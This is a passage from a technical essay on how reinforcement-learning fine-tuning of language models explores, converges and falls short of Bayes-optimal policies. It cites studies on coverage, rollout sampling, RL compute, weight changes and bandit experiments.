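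Even this eventual success assumes that training can adjust the probability of each action separately, but in a network all the probabilities depend on shared weights. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that in the worst case such a policy can have exponentially many local maxima worse than the global one. A training run could then get stuck permanently at one of them.

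### What the model never samples

The growth equations use the exact gradient, but in practice the trainer estimates it from rollouts, which are responses written by the model. If a strategy has a probability of one in a million, there is a 61% chance that none of 500,000 rollouts will use it. Until one does, the reward provides no direct information about the strategy.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, account for the rollouts needed to find a success. They start from an equation in which the success rate ρ grows at a rate proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), as under natural gradient ascent, and then measure time in rollouts. A success takes about 1/ρ rollouts to appear, so the growth rate per rollout is proportional to ρ²(1 − ρ). From a starting success rate of p, the time to reach one half is again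 about 1/p, so the natural gradient loses its large advantage for rare strategies when time is measured in rollouts.

Their experiments show that a model's success rate can level off before it has learned all it can. In one, a 3-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic puzzles, writing 16 responses to each. Standard methods, which give little weight to puzzles that the model rarely solves, raised its success rate from about 2.5% to 74%, where it levelled off. Methods that gave those puzzles more weight reached 80%. The model still rarely solved many puzzles when the standard methods levelled off, so the limit came from the training method. In two other experiments, where the model solved 30–40% of the problems before training, the weighting made no notable difference.

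Clay and colleagues manipulated the starting probability directly. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation and gave no credit for near misses. RL raised the probability of the quotation from 3.5% to 99.9% in Qwen2-7B, from 0.48% to 10% in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.31% to 0.71% in Qwen2-1.5B. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before RL or in 10,000 afterwards. These models differ in more than their starting probabilities, but a further comparison used the same model. After some supervised training on the quotation, Qwen3-8B started at 43% and reached 100% with RL.

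Theorists describe this dependence in terms of coverage, roughly how much probability the reference model gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio π*(y) / π_ref(y) over all responses. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples a learning algorithm must draw from the model grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. For the one-in-a-million strategy, the coefficient is about 22,000 with β = 0.1 and about a million with β = 0.05. Weakening the penalty therefore moves the optimum closer to the maximum reward but also increases the worst-case number of samples needed to find it.

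Foster and colleagues distinguish the computation needed to generate responses from the number of responses that must be scored. Common RL methods explore passively, scoring whatever the current model generates. Active exploration selects informative responses, which can greatly reduce the number that need scoring even when coverage is poor, but it is still subject to the lower limit on computation. Their results are for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns.

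*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a closely related setting. When the starting model gives the correct response a reasonable probability α, the number of scored responses needed grows roughly as 1/α, and no method can do much better. For problems on which the model does hardly better than chance, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. These theorems show that good coverage makes RL efficient and poor coverage can make it infeasible, but they don't establish exactly how much coverage RL requires. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) identifies the minimal conditions as an open question.

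### Exploration has to pay at the model's current level of skill

Exploration is harder to reinforce than a correct answer, because a correct answer earns its reward as soon as the model writes it, while the value of exploring depends on what the model does with the result. As an earlier section noted, a player who always takes the safe arm would have to start exploring and start using the results at the same time. A pretrained model may already do both to some degree, and the outcome depends on how strong these habits are.

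Suppose a model explores in the two-pull game, by pulling the unknown arm first, with probability *x*. After a success it stays with the unknown arm with probability *q*, and after a failure it always switches to the safe arm. If it starts with the safe arm, it stays there. Exploring then gives an average reward of 1.05 + 0.058*q*, against 1.10 for staying with the safe arm, so exploring is better only if *q* is above 6/7 (about 86%). Below that level, RL makes the model explore less, even though exploring is part of the Bayes-optimal policy. RL also raises *q*, but only through the games in which the model explores, which become rarer.

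If we write *x* and *q* as sigmoids, as before, and divide one growth equation by the other, time drops out and we can calculate the whole path. When *x* and *q* both start at 50%, exploration falls to 32% and then recovers. When *q* starts at 10%, exploration falls from 50% to about 0.02%, or one game in 5,300, before it recovers. For most of that time the average reward stays just below 1.10, so a developer would probably conclude that training had finished.

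This calculation uses exact gradients, but real rewards are noisy. The total from the best exploring plan has a standard deviation of 0.65, so it takes about 24,000 games to distinguish its average of 1.108 from 1.10 by two standard errors. The small advantage also slows learning, multiplying the times in the table by 120 even if *q* is already perfect.

The outcome depends heavily on how well the reference model already uses information. The button experiment of Guiomar and colleagues is encouraging because the reasoning models lost less through their conclusions than through their choice of evidence. A model that interprets evidence well but gathers it poorly will get more reward when it happens to gather better evidence, and RL can reinforce that. A model that gathers evidence well but interprets it poorly might learn to stop gathering it.

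### Gradual improvement and transfer

Most skills have parts that can improve separately, although the calculations so far have treated a strategy as a single unit that a model either uses or doesn't. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, it gets the whole solution right about one time in a million. If practice on easier problems raises the probability for each step to 0.8, the whole solution succeeds 1.2% of the time, and at 0.9 it succeeds 12% of the time. So by the time the model trains on the harder problem, it already produces the solution fairly often and doesn't have to find a one-in-a-million response by chance.

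Rewarding partial progress can also make the limit set by the starting model much looser. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that checking each token as the model writes it removes the exponential dependence on length. Clay and colleagues tested a similar idea on one competition mathematics problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10%, and having a second language model also give credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. But a model they had first trained to avoid the correct answer still never reached it, although its partial credit rose.

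A model that can carry out each step of a task may still fail to learn the whole task through RL. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, then used RL to reward correct sequences of two to four operations. All three carried out single operations almost perfectly, but before RL none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two learned nothing from RL. The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average success rate of 48%. According to its training records, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before RL. If it solved each of those 6 only once, it succeeded in about one in 21,000 attempts.

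Gemma's improvement suggests that the simple growth equation underestimates the growth of a strategy that applies to many problems. In the equation, each strategy grows independently, but in a network, success on one problem changes shared weights and can make success on other problems more likely. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), training on a single school mathematics problem raised a small Llama model's accuracy on a broad mathematics test from about 2% to 40%. One problem can hardly teach that much mathematics, so RL probably made the model use abilities it already had. But a small OLMo model mastered its training problem without improving on the test, and training on a problem the model solved less than 5% of the time could sharply reduce test accuracy.

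Varied training can also create a curriculum that nobody designed. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a "relay" in which mastering problems of one difficulty starts progress on the next. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, study an agent that earns much reward only if it ends up close to a target. If there is only one target and the agent's first guess is five target widths away instead of three, learning takes several hundred times as long. Spreading the task over more time steps has no such effect. When the target's position varies widely between episodes and the agent is given information about it, the exponential slowdown becomes a much milder polynomial one. The agent's weights grow temporarily during learning, which makes it explore more. The agent is linear, so the result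 shows that variety can remove the exponential slowdown, but not that it does so in language models.

The same sharing of weights can also reinforce behavior the model already has. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the effect of each update on other contexts into two components. One depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the updated context and the other context are. In the two models Tomihari measured, these representations were very similar on average, even for unrelated texts. When the representations are very similar, this component of a rewarded update raises the probability of the sampled token more than that of any other token, whatever the other context is. Since the model mostly samples tokens it already considers likely, RL tends to make it more confident and its outputs less varied. Rare exploratory moves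 then become less likely to appear later in training.

The reward still has a large effect. Mittal and colleagues compared ordinary RL, which rewarded correct answers, with a version that rewarded a model only for writing what its starting version considered probable. On a standard mathematics test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the probability reward peaked at 64%, then fell to 20% by the end of training. With rewards for correct answers, it finished at 67%. RL can therefore do more than strengthen existing preferences, although on this test most of the gain was available without information about which answers were right.

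Whether a model learns to explore depends heavily on the mix of environments it trains on. The best exploring plan earns 0.075 more than playing safe in the three-pull version of the game, nine times its advantage in the two-pull version. A model trained on both could learn to explore in the longer game and then do the same in the shorter one, where it would have learned this very slowly from the reward alone. It might equally explore in games where exploring lowers its reward, and training would correct this just as slowly because the losses are small.

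## How far real RL runs on language models go

For some recent models, RL is no longer just a brief last stage of training. This weakens the objection to the fourth premise that RL is too short to bring a pretrained model close to the Bayes-optimal policy. But a long run can still end far from that policy, and a flat reward curve is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

### What "converged" can mean

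When people say that an RL run has converged, they may mean any of four things:

- The reward curve is flat, so the average score has stopped rising noticeably.
- The gradient has vanished, so training has no direction in which to change the weights.
- The policy is the optimum of the penalised objective, which includes the KL penalty.
- The policy is the global optimum over histories, so no other rule for acting on what the agent has seen earns more reward on average.

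The theorem about Bayes-optimality concerns only the global optimum over histories.

A training curve can look flat while the model is still improving. Suppose a model gains 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training steps. It gains 3 points between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but less than half a point between steps 9,000 and 10,000. With some noise, the later stretch looks flat on a plot with a linear step axis, although continuing to step 100,000 would add another 10 points.

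The gradient can also vanish far from the optimum. As the growth equations showed, training barely changes the probability of a strategy that the model almost never uses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, adds another cause. It samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that a prompt contributes nothing to the update when all its responses earn the same reward. With 16 responses per group, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails every attempt in 85% of groups, and a model that solves it 0.1% of the time does so in 98%. The training signal therefore fades for problems the model can hardly solve as well as for those it has mastered.

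As the previous section showed, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective generally earns less than the maximum reward. Khatri and colleagues train without a KL penalty, as was done in several other large runs. Dropping the penalty removes one obstacle to reaching the global optimum, but training may still fail to find it.

A policy may reach the global optimum on only a very narrow set of tasks. In the single-problem experiment of Hu and colleagues, the Llama model's success rate on its training problem rose from about 10% to the maximum of 100% in roughly 200 rounds. Its accuracy on the broad mathematics test levelled off at about the same time, but at around 40% rather than at the maximum.

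### How long the runs are

Academic runs are often short. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, using 512 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. That makes about 1.6 million responses, or about 34 for each of the 48,000 mathematics problems in the training set.

Other runs are much longer. Khatri and colleagues report about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for ProRL, a 2025 project that tested prolonged RL on a small model. Their own largest run took 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion weights. It used a larger batch than their standard 768 responses per step, so it produced more than 5.7 million responses.

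DeepSeek also used 100,000 GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly from a pretrained model. According to Khatri and colleagues, this was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. They add that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the difference to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came only from post-training and more RL compute.

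The highest reported shares come from Composer, a series of coding models by the company Cursor. Digital Applied, a marketing firm that covers AI products, reports that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5 than for its predecessor, using the same pretrained model. Post-training then took more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites an outside estimate that Cursor's own training accounts for about 85% of total compute. That figure may include more than RL. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor trained the preceding model in two phases, continued pretraining on code-heavy data and then large-scale RL.

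These shares also depend on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining, because RL spends much of its time generating text. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of arithmetic operations takes twice as long in RL as in pretraining. RL's share of operations therefore understates its share of chip time.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes RL that kept improving a model over many thousands of steps. The model had not been trained on step-by-step reasoning from other AI models, so it had to learn this skill through RL, building on its pretraining. Microsoft AI trained three specialists in this way, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into a single model.

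RL on MAI-Thinking-1 or Composer 1.5 therefore shouldn't be called "brief". However, using a lot of compute doesn't guarantee that a run covers its tasks thoroughly. If 5.7 million responses were spread evenly over 10,000 environments, roughly the number in the LongCat report, each environment would get 570. A strategy that the model uses once in a thousand attempts would have a 43% chance of appearing at least once in a given environment, unless training elsewhere made it more common. Long tasks make this problem worse, because each attempt takes more compute.

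### How much the model changes

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of ten publicly released models before and after RL. They found that 68.5–96% of each model's weights had not changed. Some of those models learned from stored comparisons between responses. Among the four that trained on their own fresh outputs, the range was 68.5–86%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged.

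Length of training doesn't seem to explain the difference. After more than 8,000 steps, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues tracked another model through a run less than a twentieth as long, and its share of unchanged weights settled at around 80%. They concede that all these models might be severely undertrained, in which case more training would change more weights, but they consider this unlikely.

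The KL penalty also has little effect on how many weights change. In one Qwen model, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The source of the training text mattered far more. In another Qwen model, fine-tuned on its own correct answers without RL, 91% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 8% in a model trained on comparisons between unfamiliar texts. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training on text to which a model already assigns high probability requires few changes to its weights.

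DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so the 14% that changed amount to about 94 billion. The changes were spread over nearly all layers, and in the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, they were not confined to a few directions in the space of possible weights. The released files store each weight with only two or three significant digits, so rounding can hide a small change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) gives nearly the same figures for many of the same models, so it adds little independent evidence.

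Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The retrained models were almost identical to the original RL models, and one scored slightly higher on a mathematics test (72.2% against 69.8%). Changing a minority of the weights can therefore produce the whole effect of RL, so the number of unchanged weights is a poor guide to how much the behaviour has changed.

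KL divergence measures the change in behaviour more directly. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough scale. The researchers trained several models for safety with RL, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. Most settings moved the model by no more than 0.3 nats per token, and its helpfulness nearly collapsed at about that distance. These figures describe the later fine-tuning, not the RL.

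A much smaller distance per token is enough to replace one strategy with another. Suppose the reference model uses a strategy in one of every million responses, and RL makes the model use it every time without changing how the model carries it out. The KL divergence for the whole response is the natural logarithm of a million, or 13.8 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, this averages 0.014 nats per token, about a twentieth of the distance at which helpfulness nearly collapsed.

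RL also usually makes a model's outputs less varied. Researchers measure this by entropy, which is zero when the model always gives the same response. In an entropy collapse, the responses become so similar that the model hardly explores any more. Since similar responses tend to earn the same reward, the training signal shrinks too, and the lack of variety can flatten the reward curve. Khatri and colleagues counter this with a rule that sets different limits on raising and lowering a token's probability. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether higher entropy improves performance, lowers it or makes no consistent difference.

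### How much a reward can teach

The AI company Thinking Machines estimated in September 2025 that policy-gradient learning, the family of methods that includes GRPO, absorbs about one bit of information per episode. One can see why by considering a reward that is either 0 or 1. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the result provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time and 0.00002 bits when it succeeds once in a million attempts. The run of Cheng and colleagues could therefore learn at most 1.6 million bits from its rewards, or about 200 kilobytes. Microsoft AI's model, by comparison, trained on 30 trillion tokens of text before RL, and every token that the model could not predict with certainty told it something.

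This limit makes it implausible that RL could teach a model many unrelated facts. It constrains changes in strategy much less, because picking one strategy from a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 bits. A general habit such as "test the uncertain option first, then use the result" may need very little information if the model can already carry it out. The estimate therefore does not show that RL is too weak to change what a model aims at. Rewards for intermediate steps can also provide more than one bit per episode.

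### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably, an effect they call sharpening. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, the measure also counts problems that the model rarely solves.

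Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the best-known case for sharpening. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

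Accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and after RL it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But in 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model can solve only A.

To check whether the base models had guessed the answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard questions from a school mathematics test. For 24 of the 25 questions, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the RL models' solutions. Reduced entropy explained only part of the loss of coverage. When they sampled more randomly from an RL model to match the base model's entropy, its coverage improved slightly but stayed lower than the base model's.

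Their results also bear directly on premise 4. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems without a KL penalty, and its accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Each problem has a fixed answer, so a policy that had memorised all the answers would score 100%, and a network of that size could presumably store them. The final policy was therefore far from the global optimum for its training tasks.

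The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms. After training with any of them, the model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind was more than 40 percentage points below the share that the base model could solve in 256 attempts. Their conclusion covers the methods of the time. They leave open whether models trained for much longer would overtake the base models, and they suggest that interaction with an environment over many turns might help.

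ProRL is the main counterexample from longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. It used a KL penalty, periodic resets and entropy controls to keep training stable. Epoch AI likewise argues that more RL can enable a model to do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. But it adds that for tasks the model can already do with enough compute, increasing inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL.

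Cheng and colleagues found both sharpening and expansion in one study, so neither is a universal effect of RL. Mathematics training usually raised accuracy on mathematics tests but lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, the same training raised accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in coverage on one programming test.

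They also compared the models' approaches, using 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's responses used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's responses to that question. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search, a faster method.

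This doesn't prove that RL invented those approaches. If the base model used an approach 4% of the time, a sample of 16 responses would not include it about half the time. Pass@k has the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow coverage. Most of the change in pass@1024 comes from problems that the model solves around once in a thousand attempts, so a modest change in how often it uses a rare strategy can look like the gain or loss of an ability.

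The probability reward that Mittal and colleagues compared with ordinary RL tests sharpening more directly. Much of its poor final result arose because short responses tend to be more probable, so the reward favored ending early. In a version without this bias, sharpening finished at 60%, much closer to the 67% from rewarding correct answers. On harder competition problems, rewarding correct answers worked consistently better, and two methods that sharpen a model without training did worse than ordinary sampling. Making the model more confident in its existing preferences therefore accounts for much of the gain on easier problems but not on harder ones.

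Premise 4 depends less on whether a strategy is new than on how RL selects among strategies that earn the same reward. In the theory of Cheng and colleagues, this selection depends on how often the base model uses each strategy. With a vanishingly small KL penalty, RL removes the strategies that fail on a training problem and keeps the others in their original proportions. If the base model has two successful strategies and uses them 30% and 10% of the time, the trained model uses them 75% and 25% of the time. With no penalty, only the more common one survives.

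Under the same theory, if RL on one problem multiplies the odds of one strategy against another by some factor, it multiplies those odds on a new problem by that factor raised to the power *c*. The exponent *c* measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are. If training multiplies the odds by 100 and *c* is 0.5, the odds on the new problem rise tenfold, even if the strategy doesn't work there. The theory assumes that these representations stay fixed during RL, a considerable simplification. The theory fits the finding that training on the same mathematics problems changed the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tasks.

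### Ceilings on reward curves

Khatri and colleagues tried to predict how far a run can go. They fitted the score *R* on new problems of the same kind as the training problems to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, a run has made 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

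The predictions worked well for stable training methods. Khatri and colleagues combined the best techniques they had tested into a method called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first half of its 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. In their comparison of methods, ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02.

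This ceiling can be lower than the highest score that a policy could achieve. In an earlier experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision. That change doesn't affect which answers are correct or how much reward they earn, so the curve with the 0.52 ceiling was heading for a plateau well below what the same model could reach.

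Other choices moved the ceiling too. Longer responses and larger batches raised it, although both slowed early progress. A larger model passed the smaller one's final score using a sixth of the RL compute. The fitted ceiling is a forecast for one combination of model, data and training method. Developers can use it to predict when more compute for that combination will stop being worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how close the policy is to Bayes-optimal.

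The ceiling can be hard to forecast early in a run. Cheng and colleagues fitted their results up to step 200 with both an S-shaped curve and a formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount, and the two fitted almost equally well. When they continued to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to steady growth, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. Steady growth cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but they note that the plateau typically appears after the point where most runs with limited compute end.

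Microsoft AI also reports steady gains of this kind, so at least one large recent model kept improving over thousands of steps. This counts equally against the view that RL quickly exhausts what a pretrained model can do and the view that such a model has already reached the optimum.

The fitted ceilings also come from mathematics and programming problems in which the model gives one answer and receives a score. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn interaction to future work. A model could gain most from exploring and responding to feedback in those settings, but a ceiling on single-answer accuracy doesn't measure how well it does either.

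## How well RL-fine-tuned language models adapt in tests

Researchers have tested language models before and after RL on bandit games and on puzzles that allow several attempts. RL usually improves performance, and models adapt best when training rewards learning from one attempt to the next. None of the six main studies compares a trained model with the Bayes-optimal policy for its training tasks. But in some, another policy did better than the trained model on those tasks, which is good evidence that the model was not Bayes-optimal.

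### Exploration before RL

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models can explore using only the information in their context. The models did not explore reliably in simple bandit games. GPT-4 played better with some prompts, and a summary of past results helped more than a raw list of pulls and rewards.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, divided the problem into three weaknesses. They mainly tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. In their main game, the model presses one of several coloured buttons at each of 50 steps, and the prompt lists its earlier presses and rewards.

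The most common weakness was greediness, or favouring the best of the few options already tried. With ten buttons and step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the two larger ones tried 65%. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten steps. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried about 25%.

The second weakness, frequency bias, is a tendency to repeat the most common action in the history, regardless of its reward. When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repetitions of one action, the smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, and the largest 14%. A model that imitates experts would make the same error if it treated its own past choices as an expert's. Schmied and colleagues suspect that supervised pretraining causes the bias, but they also consider that small models may lack the ability to avoid it.

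The third is a gap between working out the right action and taking it. The researchers asked the largest model to apply the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often, then picks the button with the highest score. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But in 64% of those cases, the model pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried instead of the one it had calculated to be best.

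### What RL changes

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with RL for 30,000 updates, using a KL penalty and a pool of 512 games, and tested them on new games. Regret fell for both models. The share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried rose by about 12 percentage points, although after 10,000 updates it had been exploring less than at the start. The earlier calculation for the two-pull game showed a similar dip, because exploring doesn't increase reward until the player has learned to use the results, but the experiment doesn't establish that the cause was the same.

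RL also halved the smallest model's frequency bias, from 70% to 35% of choices, when the history contained few repetitions, but the bias stayed high when there were many. In tic-tac-toe, RL raised the same model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing almost every game to winning as often as it lost.

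In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights under conditions unusually close to those of the theorem. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new games, each with five arms and 50 pulls. The prompt listed the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm, which is all a player needs to remember in these games. Training used PPO, a standard policy-gradient RL method, without a KL penalty.

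They compared three rewards:

- The original reward is the payout of each pull.
- The strategic reward is 1 for choosing the arm with the highest true average and 0 for the lowest, with the other arms in between. This removes the noise in the payouts.
- The algorithmic reward is 1 if the model chooses the same arm as UCB would, and 0 otherwise.

The strategic reward can change the Bayes-optimal policy, although Chen and colleagues say that reducing noise in this way should not. Subtracting the best arm's average leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the strategic reward also divides by the difference between the best and worst arms. This gives games with very similar arms more weight than they have under the original reward.

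The researchers also trained models by supervised fine-tuning on about 32,000 worked examples of UCB calculations. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model in games where the arms' average payouts and the noise in each payout follow a bell curve. The last column shows the number of games in which the player never chose the best arm from pull 150 to pull 300.

| Player | Average reward, first 50 pulls | Average reward, 300 pulls | Greedy choices, first 50 pulls | Best arm abandoned, out of 64 games |
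|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 49% | 0 |
| RL, original reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 78% | 3 |
| RL, strategic reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 84% | 4 |
| RL, algorithmic reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85% | 6 |
| Supervised on UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 84% | 4 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 83% | 3 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 67% | 0 |
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 90% | 16 |

Training with any of the three rewards greatly improved the model, and the trained models still played well in games six times as long as those in training. For comparison, a player who always knew the best arm would average about 1.16 per pull. The trained models also did well with ten arms and when payouts were 0 or 1. They did worse when the noise was large compared with the differences between arms, so that a few early results could easily mislead them.

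Supervised fine-tuning transferred less reliably. A model trained on games with payouts of 0 and 1 made arithmetic errors when rewards were negative. For 78% of its choices in one test, it did not pick the arm that came out best in its own calculations.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training makes models greedier and more likely to abandon the best arm too early. The table supports this for the larger model, but the counts are small, and the version trained on payouts abandoned the best arm no more often than UCB. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the effect depended on the reward. It abandoned the best arm in 8 of 64 games before training, 5 after RL on payouts, 1 after RL on the strategic reward and 11 after RL on the algorithmic reward.

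Schmied and colleagues, by contrast, found that RL made a model explore more. The models' starting points may explain the difference, since RL apparently moved each model in whichever direction earned more reward. The small Gemma model started out exploring too little, whereas the larger Qwen model chose the best-looking arm only 49% of the time in the first 50 pulls, less often than UCB or Thompson sampling.

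### Why an optimal player may abandon the better arm

A Bayes-optimal player can also abandon the better arm. In the two-pull game, the player is right to switch to the safe arm after the unknown arm fails once. Given that failure, there is still a 0.45², or about 20%, chance that *p* is above the safe arm's 0.55.

This can happen even in a game without end. Suppose each reward counts 5% less than the one before it. Taking the safe arm forever is then worth 0.55/0.05 = 11. After two failures in a row, the unknown arm has an expected payout of 0.25. Even if a third pull revealed *p* exactly, so that the player could always choose the better arm afterwards, the expected total would be only

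0.25 + 19 × 0.560 = 10.9.

Here 0.560 is the average payout of the better arm, given the two failures, and 19 is the combined weight of all later pulls. Since a real pull reveals much less than this, the player should switch to the safe arm. The safe arm gives no information about *p*, so the player never has a reason to switch back. Yet the unknown arm is still better with probability 0.45³, or about 9%.

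In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild published the classic version of this result, in which a shop experiments with prices to learn what customers will pay. If the shop discounts future profits, its optimal policy can lead it to charge the wrong price forever.

The endless game uses the same discount that Chen and colleagues applied to the original and strategic rewards. Under that discount, a reward 50 pulls away counts for only 8% as much as an immediate one, and training games ended after 50 pulls. Their measure of abandonment covers 300 pulls, so it partly tests for patience that the training did not reward. Permanent abandonment is a concern for anyone who wants to use such a model in long tasks, but it isn't evidence of a Bayes gap on the training tasks.

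The model trained to imitate UCB shows even more clearly that average reward and abandonment are separate matters. It abandoned the best arm more often than any other trained version of the larger model, yet over 300 pulls it also chose the best arm most often, 86% of the time compared with 81% for UCB. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used a formula that resembles UCB. For an arm with average reward Q and N pulls, after *t* pulls in total, the two formulas are

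UCB: Q + C √(log t / N)

The model's version: Q + C √(log(N + 1) / N).

For an arm with two pulls, the UCB bonus grows from 1.40C after 50 total pulls to 1.69C after 300, where C is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. A neglected arm therefore eventually gets pulled again. In the model's version, the bonus stays at 0.74C until the model pulls that arm again, which may never happen. In one printed example, the model also departed from its own formula by leaving out the square root for three of the five arms.

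### Comparing a model with the optimum

To test properly whether a model adapts optimally, researchers would calculate the Bayes-optimal policy for the training distribution, with the same number of pulls and the same discount, and compare its average reward with the model's on the same games. Mikulik and colleagues did this for small LSTM networks on bandits. The games used by Chen and colleagues would suit such a test well, because their arms are independent and a Gittins index rule should come close to the optimum. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Schmied and colleagues made this comparison.

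Standard algorithms are a poor substitute for the Bayes-optimal policy in short games. Schmied and colleagues treat UCB as the upper limit on performance, but with 20 buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB after 50 steps. UCB has to try every button once, which takes 40% of the steps. The researchers attribute the result to the short game, but UCB is still not optimal for an agent whose task is that game.

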